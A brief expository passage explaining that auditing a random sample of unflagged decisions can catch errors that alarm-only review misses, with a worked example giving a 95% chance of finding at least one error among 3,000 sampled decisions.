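Checking every decision may be too expensive, but checking a random sample can still reveal errors that raised no alarm, which analysts would miss if they checked only the alarms. If one in 1,000 decisions that raised no alarm was wrong, analysts who checked 3,000 of them at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one error.
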